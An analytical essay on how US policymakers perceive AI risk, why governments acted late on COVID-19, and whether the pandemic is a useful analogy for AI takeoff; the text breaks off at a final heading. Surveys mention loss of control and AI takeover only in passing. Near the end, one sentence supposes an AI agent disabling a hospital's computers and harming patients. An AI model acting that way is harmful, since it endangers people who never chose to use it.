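Only 56 people, about half the sample, answered both questions. Of these, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the limit of what they would tolerate. Roughly 25 put it above their limit, nine put it in the same range as their limit, and 22 put it below. The nine may not have thought the risk too high, because someone who estimated it at 1% and would tolerate 4% could have ticked "1% to under 5%" both times.

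So 45% of the 56 respondents clearly thought the risk exceeded what they would accept, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most respondents believe this. Even if IST had drawn the 56 at random, the margin of error on the 61% would be about ±13 points, so the sample could not establish that a majority of practitioners shared the view. It is still remarkable that about 25 people with this kind of experience think their country is taking an unacceptable risk of mass death.

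Few respondents wanted a drastic change. On the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38% chose "balanced", 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. The gap between safety and speed is about three people in a sample of 111, though IST's foreword describes the result as a tilt towards caution. Opinion was clearer on specific uses. For example, 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 61% wanted the US to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

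### Slow responses and independent testing

When IST asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose speed of response, 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks and 38% chose coordination between government and companies. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Everyone saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top, but this probably doesn't fully explain the 11-point lead for speed of response.

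The finding on government's capacity to test AI is softer, because it comes from written answers. Respondents described a government that has no independent way to check how AI systems behave and therefore has to take companies' claims on trust. IST doesn't report how many wrote this. Its foreword speaks of "agreement" on the point, while the results section attributes it to a "cluster" of respondents. They did rate testing as the most effective safeguard against catastrophe, with 74% scoring it four or five out of five. (Another page of the same report gives 79%.)

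Those written answers are also the survey's closest thing to evidence of what other officials know. Many respondents thought their colleagues underestimated the pace of AI progress and assumed they had more time than they do. Several blamed a shortage of technical expertise among senior officials. One thought leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. However, IST had asked for "the most significant gap" in the national security community's understanding, so anyone who thought there was no serious gap had to skip the question or dispute its premise.

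### Whom the 111 respondents represent

IST recruited its respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It invited 350 people and offered them $150 each, and a little under a third took part. Of the respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their current job. The survey therefore shows what people who already work on AI think, and probably overstates how much attention the wider national security community pays to AI.

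The survey provides even less evidence about legislators. Only 17% of the respondents with government experience, about 16 people, had worked in Congress, and that figure includes staff and support agencies as well as members. The foreword presents the sample size as a protection against bias, but sample size can't protect against bias when the respondents are hand-picked.

The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. IST says its funders don't determine its conclusions. The choice of questions may reflect the partnership, since loss of control was one of the project's stated subjects from the start. But it seems unlikely that recruitment simply favoured people who fear an AI takeover, because most respondents put extinction below 1%. Their leading worry was also a more conventional one, misuse of AI by adversaries, which 72% ranked among the top three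 threats to national security, compared with 39% for humans gradually ceding decisions to AI.

### State legislators and party politics

Surveys of legislators reach a less specialised group, but few legislators answer them. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 and received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of under 2%. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole in sex and length of service, but it was 65% Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Those who replied may still have been unusually interested in AI.

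Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly, but the sample included only about 43 Democrats, so a real gap of 15 points could easily have gone undetected.

Almost all the legislators (96%) supported careful management of AI. Jacobson and colleagues borrowed much of their wording from surveys of the public, so this is one of the few questions on which officials' and the public's answers can be compared. In a 2018 GovAI survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed. The legislators' figure is higher, but the question reveals little about either group because hardly anyone would oppose careful management.

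The parties divided when the questions became more specific.

| State legislators' view, 2021–22 | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
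| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI, so whether officials should know more about AI was already a partisan question before ChatGPT was released.

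Jacobson and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at how four AI laws passed. A new issue has no party line, so legislators judge it by whichever familiar dispute it most resembles. In 2019 Idaho's legislature debated a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. Supporters then argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software works. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. The bill also had help from the bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail.

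In Colorado, party support for bills on AI depended heavily on the dispute each bill brought to mind. A 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms set insurance companies against civil rights groups and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, the same legislature restricted facial recognition in schools and policing with some Republican support, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics gave evidence for the facial recognition bill, while none had appeared in the insurance debate. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that neutral experts help to keep an issue from becoming partisan, but the two bills differed in too many other ways to establish this.

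They also warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported making employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. When a 2021 amendment required some employers to report applicants' race, a group of Republicans voted against it. Democrats may have accepted the weak 2019 law as a first step, and Republicans as a way to avoid a stronger one. Since all four laws passed, the study can't show how often party conflict stops an AI bill.

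Support for regulation among local officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, with Democrats more in favour than Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and Pew's measure of public concern rose by 14 points over the same period. Different officials answered each year, so part of the rise in their support may reflect who replied, but officials and the public both seem to have reacted to ChatGPT's release.

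More recent polls suggest that many legislators are still undecided. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a March poll of 40 members of Ohio's legislature, in which 38% were undecided about whether government should use AI more. Among Democrats, 73% chose the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 28% of Republicans, who leaned towards the states. The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% of Democrats who preferred state regulation would be one person.

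Congressional aides appear keener on a compromise. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that 57% of them favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, though the word "reasonable" may have increased support.

Only 10% of the Ohio legislators said they saw AI mainly as a threat to jobs. This figure is not comparable to the 70% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, because a legislator can expect job losses and still see AI mainly as something else.

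### Policymakers who ask chatbots

AI is also becoming a source of information for policymakers. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports an April 2026 survey by the consultancy Penta Group, in which 27% of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Congress has 535 voting members, so at least 74% of the respondents must have been staff or officials. Axios doesn't explain how Penta recruited the respondents.

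The 27% probably understates AI's influence. In the same survey, 42% named background research as a main use of AI, so at least 15% use it for research, and presumably learn from it, without saying that it informs their view. Axios also notes that policymakers named AI as an influence about as often as experts and web searches. If only about a quarter said that experts inform their perspective, they must have taken the question to mean something stronger than ordinary use, or were allowed to name only a few sources.

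Policymakers use AI far more than the public does. Six in ten told Penta that they use it at least once a day. In YouGov's survey the same month, 18% of American adults said they did, even though YouGov defined AI broadly. Much of the gap must come from policymakers' education and desk jobs, so a comparison with other office workers would be fairer.

Among federal policymakers, 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats use AI daily. This gap could affect how the parties understand and regulate the technology, as Axios suggests. But frequent use is weak evidence that policymakers understand AI, because among the public, regular users were no better than anyone else at explaining how a chatbot produces its answers.

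State legislatures are adopting AI quickly because many have so few staff. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) reports a National Conference of State Legislatures survey in which 44% of legislative staff had used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024. The newsletter State of the Art quotes the conference's Will Clark as saying the true share is probably higher, because some people won't admit to using AI. Kansas lawmakers told reporters they had used chatbots to summarise bills before a vote and to read up on unfamiliar issues, according to Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026).

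Using AI can make legislators better informed. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, told The Economist that she checks lobbyists' statements with AI during hearings and has caught some of them lying. A part-time legislator without researchers might otherwise have had to take the lobbyist's word.

Using chatbots can also mislead legislators. Kent Roe, a Republican legislator in South Dakota, sometimes runs the same prompt ten or even a hundred times to find the right answer. Repetition helps when a chatbot's mistakes are random, but a chatbot that has learned something false will repeat it, and the legislator will become more confident in the wrong answer.

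The Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with non-partisan analysis, has tested AI on one of its own tasks, summarising bills. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3% of the AI's summaries met the service's standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Some of the others may still have been useful, because a summary can fall short of those standards and still give a legislator the gist. The director was also asking for $1.6 million for specialist staff and a better model, so she had a reason to emphasise the failures.

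Congress has rules on using AI, but few people there seem to know them. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. The House bars staff from giving chatbots constituents' personal information and from letting AI finalise legislation. Most interviewees said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber punishing someone for breaking them. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. The Post learned of another case because an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's reply, including the words "Claude responded", into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill.

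Congress has to regulate the companies that make these chatbots. Orchinik and Rand's persuasive chatbot shifted people's political views. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to persuade, so their effect on legislators is presumably smaller. But a legislator who asks a chatbot whether its maker should be liable for the harm it causes is relying on a product of a company with a stake in the answer.

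## Why were governments slow to act on COVID-19?

Governments can have expert advice about a danger and still act late. By the end of January 2020, scientists had sequenced the new virus and shown that it spread between people, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an international emergency. Most governments did little until March.

Two official reviews examined why governments were slow to act. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) covers the international response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (November 2025) covers decisions by the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and describes their response as "too little, too late".

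### From Wuhan to lockdown

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 December 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan, China, warn hospitals about pneumonia of unknown origin |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | Scientists make the virus's genetic sequence public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people |
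| 23 January | Wuhan locks down |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 5 March | England has its first COVID-19 death |
| 9 March | Italy locks down |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |
| 16 March | The UK government advises people to limit social contact and households with symptoms to stay at home |
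| 23 March | The UK government orders a lockdown |

WHO learned of the outbreak quickly, on 31 December, by three routes, including an email from Taiwan's disease control agency, but its formal procedure was slower. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January, split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and agreed to recommend it only a week later. The Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It also argues that WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. Instead, WHO warned that such spread was possible but kept reporting a lack of definitive evidence for it until 19 January.

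Governments lost weeks after the declaration, compared with the days lost to those earlier delays. The declaration was the highest alert WHO could issue, and the committee said that countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. Many governments seem not to have understood this. During February, calls grew for WHO to use the word "pandemic", although the international rules on health emergencies didn't contain it at the time.

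### Why February was a "lost month"

Both reviews call February 2020 a lost month. One cause was weak testing. Countries at first tested mainly people with symptoms who had recently travelled from Wuhan, so they found mostly cases linked to China and missed local spread. In the UK, it became clear only by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than previous estimates. If cases double every three days and the true number is four times the estimate, the epidemic is six days further on than ministers think.

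Ministers also had false confidence in their preparations. The UK Inquiry found that the Department of Health and Social Care had given misleading assurances, and that people in government widely believed the country was well prepared. Other countries were overconfident too. Governments' ratings of their own preparedness averaged 64 out of 100, and an academic ranking, the Global Health Security Index, put the United States first. According to the Independent Panel, these measures did not predict how well countries would do, because they gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to respond fast. Governments never carried out most of the improvements that eleven high-level commissions had recommended since the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

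The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gave high-quality advice at great speed, but the government didn't make its aims clear to the group. Scientists can estimate what a measure will do, but whether it is right depends on the aim. A government that wants as few infections as possible should act at once, while one that only wants to keep hospitals from overflowing might wait. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement as the Inquiry's chair, Hallett criticises ministers' repeated claim to be "following the science". The claim gave the false impression that ministers were basing their decisions solely on SAGE's advice, and some of the scientists received threats as a result.

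All four UK governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, so ignorance can't fully explain the delay. Yet The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* recounts that the Cabinet didn't meet during the February half-term break, and that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meeting of the government's emergency committee that month. No UK government planned for a possible lockdown, although Wuhan had been in one since January.

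According to the Independent Panel, governments were slow to act because "wait and see" seemed less damaging than acting before anyone was certain how serious the virus was. Acting would have had immediate and visible downsides, and governments had some reason to fear a false alarm. SARS, a related disease, had killed 774 people in 2003 and then disappeared, and swine flu had turned out milder than many experts feared.

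Waiting for certainty is especially risky in an epidemic because the most convincing evidence arrives late. People who die of COVID-19 typically caught it about three weeks earlier. If daily infections double every three days, they grow 128-fold in that time. A minister who waits for deaths to rise is therefore reacting to a much smaller epidemic than the one already under way.

### Autumn 2020 and after

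By the autumn of 2020, some of these causes no longer applied. The UK had more testing and better data, scientists understood the virus better, and experts had long predicted a second wave. The governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast still acted late, and Hallett called the repetition "inexcusable".

England limited gatherings to six people on 14 September and introduced local tiers of restrictions a month later. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles et al., 2021) estimated that under these rules each infected person still infected more than one other on average, so the epidemic kept growing. The UK Inquiry concluded that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the lockdown that began on 5 November or made it unnecessary. Wales received advice on 5 October to tighten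 restrictions and began its two-week "firebreak" 18 days later. Northern Ireland's divided ministers chose four weeks of restrictions, although their advisers had recommended six.

Scotland did better by imposing strict local measures quickly, and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. But all four governments were slow to respond to Alpha, a more transmissible variant that emerged in Kent. They kept their plans to relax the rules over Christmas while cases rose, then locked down again.

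Poor information is therefore a weak explanation for the autumn delays. Ministers more likely delayed because they had seen how much harm a lockdown does and hoped milder measures would be enough. But wanting to avoid another lockdown was also a reason to act sooner, since milder measures are more likely to work while cases are few.

The governments responded better to the Delta variant, which emerged in March 2021. They postponed planned relaxations of restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated first. The Inquiry credits them with learning from the earlier lockdowns, but the decision was also easier because vaccination gave them a clear reason to wait and some idea of how long. They still had no detailed plans for a variant that could overcome immunity, though advisers had repeatedly identified this as the biggest strategic risk. The Omicron variant, which spread that winter, was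 milder than earlier variants, but more than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022.

### What a week's delay does

Suppose cases double every three days, as confirmed cases in the United States did in March 2020. Daily cases then grow by a factor of $2^{t/3}$ in *t* days, so 100 cases a day become about 500 after a week and 102,400 after 30 days. *The effect of large-scale anti-contagion policies on the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers China, France, Iran, Italy, South Korea and the US, describes the virus's natural early spread as almost perfectly exponential, because nearly everyone could still catch it.

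By the same calculation, if a government brings all its measures forward by a week and people respond in the same way, the epidemic is a fifth of the size when the measures take effect and stays at about that fraction afterwards, which implies 80% fewer deaths. The UK Inquiry's figure is much lower, at 48%, or about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It comes from the model by Knock and colleagues, who estimated that deaths would have fallen from 48,600 to 25,600.

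One reason for the difference is that cases in England doubled more slowly than every three days. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day before the measures took effect, doubling every 3.6 days. At that rate, cases multiply by $1.21^7$, or 3.8, in a week, so acting a week earlier would have cut them by about 74%. The paper's full simulation gave the same answer. It assumed that deaths would fall in proportion, which meant about 34,000 fewer by 1 June.

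Care homes probably explain much of the remaining gap between 74% and 48%. Knock and colleagues modelled them separately and found that the virus kept spreading faster inside them after lockdown began, while it slowed elsewhere. Care homes accounted for about 28% of deaths in the first wave. If an earlier lockdown had prevented none of those deaths and 74% of the others, total deaths would have fallen by 53%. An earlier lockdown would presumably have prevented some care-home deaths too, pushing the total reduction further above 48%, so other differences between the models must also matter.

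All these estimates are uncertain. Knock and colleagues estimate that between 15,900 and 38,400 people would have died under an earlier lockdown, so it could have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. Their estimates also changed as they improved the model. In December 2020, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020) estimated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths by 57%, from 36,700 to 15,700.

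The 23,000 figure also covers only the first wave. Knock and colleagues point out that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which the government could have avoided by introducing its autumn measures earlier. Given how late it introduced them, it might not have done so.

### Who disputes the 23,000

In February 2026, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the way the Inquiry presented the figure. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, it criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for stating that modelling had "established" the effect, since no model can do that. The Inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word was too definitive, but said the overall finding stood because it rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard, not just on one model.

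The regulator also found that the summary had misdescribed the scenario. The summary attributed the 23,000 to bringing the lockdown forward from 23 to 16 March, but Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed that the model had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

Arnold and colleagues estimated that cases grew by about 6% a day under the voluntary measures, or by a factor of 1.5 in a week. Bringing forward only the lockdown would remove a week of this slower growth and lower the peak by about a third. Bringing forward the voluntary measures as well would instead remove a week of growth at 21% a day. Much of the benefit that the summary attributed to an earlier lockdown would therefore have come from starting the voluntary measures earlier.

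Other critics reject the estimate altogether. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports a challenge from Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. An article in UnHerd (2025) called the 48% figure "simply not credible". It cited a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. It also cited a comparison of countries, which found that those that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths.

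Comparisons between countries are a weak test of whether earlier lockdowns saved more lives, because governments facing the worst outbreaks had the strongest reasons to lock down. Lockdowns could therefore be associated with high death rates even if they worked. Models, on the other hand, can overstate a measure's effect. Modellers usually infer it from how much transmission fell afterwards, but some people would have stayed at home anyway after watching the news from Italy. If fear of rising deaths kept people at home, an order issued before deaths rose would have had less effect than the model assumes.

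Timing also matters less when an epidemic is already slowing. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a modelling study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, found that earlier lockdowns would have substantially cut hospital admissions in most cases. For the second lockdown, which began when people were already reducing their contacts, the results for starting a week earlier were inconclusive. In England in March 2020, cases were still growing fast, so earlier action would very probably have saved thousands of lives, but nobody can say with confidence whether the number was nearer 10,000 or 30,000.

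### Did people misunderstand exponential growth?

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. People often picture such quantities as growing by the same amount each day. Earlier research found the bias even in people with mathematical training. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies from the second half of March 2020. Each had more than 500 US adults, according to a press release on therapytoronto.ca.

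In the first study, people guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's early remarks, which emphasized how few cases there were.

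The second study randomly assigned some participants to read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. These participants made more accurate guesses and supported social distancing more than the control group did. If the warning had no effect, a difference in support this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the control group wasn't given the alarming news about how fast cases were doubling, and that news may have changed participants' views more than learning about the common mistake did.

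The third study avoided this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. All the participants then predicted the number 15 days ahead, but one group first predicted the numbers at three-day intervals along the way. That group's final predictions were 173% higher than the control group's, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Here too, chance alone would produce a difference in support this large about 2% of the time. This is better evidence that understanding growth changes people's opinions, at least for a few minutes.

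Understanding exponential growth may not change what people do. Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, surveyed 6,880 people in Chile, China, Italy and the US in April and May 2020. They asked how long a flu would take to infect a city of a million people if it began with one person and each infected person infected two more per day. They counted "three weeks" as correct, and the share of people who chose it ranged from 13% in the US to 22% in Italy. These people were generally no more willing than others to wear a mask or avoid crowds. Worry about the virus was a much better predictor of that willingness.

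The answer key was probably wrong. If every infected person infects two more each day, the total triples daily and passes a million on day 13, so the best answer is "two weeks". "Three weeks" is right only if each person infects two others and then stops. The main finding still holds, because willingness to take precautions varied little across most of the answers.

Both sets of results can be true. Lammers and colleagues measured support for a policy immediately after a lesson, while Podkul and colleagues asked about personal precautions after most people had seen weeks of news about the virus. Fear may lead people to stay at home even if they can't do the calculation.

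None of these studies tested ministers, who had modellers to do the calculations for them. By mid-March the UK's governments had clear advice that exponential growth would lead to an unacceptable loss of life. Exponential growth bias may have made advice feel less urgent in February, but it explains the public's doubts better than the government's.

### Places that acted early

Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020, and South Korea, with about 52 million people, recorded around 900. England, with about 56 million people, had recorded more than 66,000 by 2 December. Taiwan had started early. It and Hong Kong had announced plans to screen travellers by 1 January, before WHO had alerted other governments, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic*.

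The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed 28 countries with high, medium and low death rates for its main report. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Viet Nam were among those that tried to stop the virus rather than slow it down. The successful countries identified cases quickly, traced contacts, provided places to isolate and gave people social and economic support. Relying on a single measure, such as masks or school closures, did not work.

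Several of these places had learned from earlier epidemics. After SARS, the worst-affected Asian governments set up clear chains of command and new central health agencies. In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, infected 185 people in South Korea and killed 38. It cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism and $1 billion for the response, or nearly $20 million per case. A government that has lost that much to a small outbreak is less likely to underestimate the cost of waiting. South Korea afterwards allowed its regulator to approve new tests in an emergency, and the regulator approved a COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020.

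Copying the response to SARS exactly would have been a mistake. People with SARS did not pass it on until several days after their symptoms began, so screening and isolating the sick could stop it. People can spread COVID-19 before they feel ill, and around 17% to 20% of infected people never develop symptoms. The institutions that governments built after SARS were more useful than the specific measures used against it, because those institutions could adapt as evidence came in.

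Experience of an earlier epidemic was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good response. New Zealand did well without a serious SARS outbreak, while Canada, where SARS had killed 44 people, had a far higher COVID-19 death rate than South Korea. Geography does not fully explain the differences either. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, but so is Great Britain, which did badly, while Thailand and Viet Nam did well early on despite their long land borders. However, the Panel's comparison stops in March 2021, before Delta caused large outbreaks in Thailand and Viet Nam. Early success gave them time but did not guarantee that they would avoid high death tolls later.

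### Were some restrictions too severe?

Governments could have acted too slowly and still imposed some restrictions that did more harm than good. Hallett accepts that lockdowns damaged the economy, disrupted childhood, delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses and harmed people's mental health. None of the UK's governments looked closely enough at what closing schools would do to children. The slogan "Stay at Home" was easy to follow, but it discouraged some people from seeking medical help.

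Some results from the model behind the 23,000 figure support critics of the restrictions. Knock and colleagues estimated that ending England's first lockdown two weeks earlier would have led to 9,400 more deaths by December 2020, but the range ran from 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more. It is therefore uncertain whether those last two weeks, which burdened millions of people, reduced deaths. In the model, halving contact between care-home residents and the general public also made little difference to deaths in care homes. Limits on visits separated families from dying relatives, and this result is a reason to doubt that tighter limits would have saved many lives, though it doesn't show that ending all visits would have been useless.

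It is harder to settle whether England needed a compulsory lockdown at all. The Inquiry says that by 23 March ministers had no real choice. Arnold and colleagues estimate that cases were still doubling about every 12 days under the voluntary measures. Critics can reply that the government gave those measures only a week. Hallett partly agrees. She thinks that introducing them sooner would have left time to see whether they worked, and that a lockdown might then conceivably have been unnecessary.

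Delay may also have made the lockdown longer. Arnold and colleagues estimated that if both the voluntary measures and the lockdown had begun a week earlier, England could have reached the same low level of new cases after 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69. If they are right, people who think the lockdown was too long also have reason to wish the government had acted sooner.

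## Is COVID-19 a good guide to AI?

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, written during the first months of the pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) considered what it implied for slow takeoff, a scenario in which AI transforms the world over years, leaving time to learn from earlier systems. Krakovna thought governments' handling of COVID-19 was a reason to doubt that slow takeoff would be safer than a sudden change.

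Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast compared with normal economic growth. Krakovna took her definition from Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year ($2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$), whereas the world economy normally grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double.

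A slow takeoff should let institutions learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that governments had the same chances during COVID-19 and that most missed them.

Governments had experience of SARS, but failed to apply its lessons to a virus that people could spread without feeling ill. General AI may similarly differ from its predecessors, so a safeguard that works on one generation might fail on the next. Western governments also had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, and most didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity, even though these precautions were cheap and experts had described the danger for years. Krakovna reasoned that governments would do no better with a danger that is harder to picture.

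Agreement also came too late to be useful. In March 2020, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, because people can dismiss each advance as not real AI.

She concluded that unless institutions improve before general AI arrives, it isn't clear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one. She called the post "fairly speculative" and told a commenter that the pandemic had changed her estimate of AI risk only slightly.

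The part about experience is too pessimistic, since South Korea and Taiwan did learn from earlier epidemics. COVID-19 supports the narrower claim that governments learn much more from disasters that hurt their own countries than from disasters elsewhere.

In a later comment, Krakovna gave evidence on both sides. Britain delayed its response to the Alpha variant to avoid "cancelling Christmas", and Canada and the UK imposed travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she believed governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one, and that small AI disasters could prepare them for larger ones. The British record only partly supports this, because three of the four UK governments were late again in autumn 2020.

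### What commenters disputed

One commenter pointed out that most governments took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if AI took years to become dangerous. The commenter also thought AI offered a better chance of prevention, because developers can study the failures of weak systems before they build strong ones. Governments can't stop every new virus from emerging and mostly have to limit the damage. Krakovna replied that governments can make pandemics less likely, for instance through better laboratory safety. The commenter also saw a disadvantage in having more time, since there may never be a crisis that forces a decision.

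Another commenter thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly and brought much of the world to a halt within weeks, while in a slow takeoff everyone would see AI doing a large share of the world's work long before it became dangerous. Krakovna replied that the response after January 2020 resembles a takeoff lasting months, while the years of poor preparation before it resemble a slow one. If she is right, the best evidence for her argument is governments' failure to prepare in the years after swine flu, rather than the lost month of February 2020.

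In a later online discussion of the same comparison, one participant attributed some countries' success to experience of SARS, trust in institutions, technical capacity, the government's ability to do many things quickly, and having an adviser who understood the problem when politicians panicked. This person thought a good adviser could usually steer a president towards a fairly sensible response to AI. Britain is a counterexample, since its ministers had good advice and still acted late. Another participant objected that if good responses depended on things that will have no equivalent for AI, such as recent experience of SARS, then the success of Taiwan or South Korea gives little reason for optimism about AI.

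### "Think back to February 2020"

The comparison reached a much larger audience in February 2026 through an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company. In the version published by Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to remember when a few people were worried about a virus overseas and everyone else thought they were odd. About three weeks later, he wrote, "the entire world changed". He thought AI was at the same stage, when concern seemed overblown, and that what followed would be much bigger than COVID-19.

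His main evidence was his own job. He could describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours and come back to finished software that the AI had tested itself. He expected law, finance, medicine and other office work to change in the same way, and reported that people building the systems thought this would take one to five years. He also argued that most people judge AI by free versions more than a year behind the paid ones. He advised paying for the best model, practising with it for an hour a day and building up savings.

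Shumer seems to have been right about programming, where AI now writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind. But by his own figures, his comparison with COVID-19 is poor, because a government or a worker with one to five years to prepare can do far more than one with three weeks. Ten months after the essay, nothing as abrupt as March 2020 has happened. Shumer was also warning individuals about their jobs, whereas Krakovna was asking whether institutions would notice a danger to everyone.

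In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply with almost the same title, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) called the essay irresponsible. Both hold posts at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. They see AI as an opportunity for anyone with a smartphone, and they object that opening with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people. They argue that fear of AI is already pushing legislators to clamp down on it, and that panic during COVID was badly calibrated even to the threat of COVID itself.

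They also wrongly accuse Shumer of contradicting himself, because he writes that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future and then describes building apps from a few sentences, as anybody could. A person can make excellent use of a product and have no say in how its maker tests it. Their point about panic is better, because governments in 2020 did impose some restrictions whose benefit is doubtful. But the same governments had also waited too long, partly because they feared overreacting, so the pandemic can't show that fear is always the greater danger.

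The technology broadcaster John Coogan answered Shumer on the day Fortune's version came out, when the original had already gone viral on X. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objected that infections follow a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off as the virus runs out of people. In the simplest version, the number of people infected so far, $I$, grows at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = rI\left(1 - \frac{I}{K}\right)$$

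where $r$ is the early growth rate and $K$ is the largest number who can ever catch the virus. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone in February 2020. When 1% of those people have had the virus, the bracket equals 0.99, and growth is only 1% slower than a pure exponential.

Coogan's other objection is stronger. Anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everyone, whereas coding tools change programming long before they change surgery or teaching. He expects many bottlenecks and time to adjust. One of his readers called AI a "reverse COVID", because people who work with their hands and face to face have the least to worry about. This is true of jobs, but not of every risk. An AI agent that disabled a hospital's computers could harm patients who had never used a chatbot.

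### How fast the danger grows, and how to measure it

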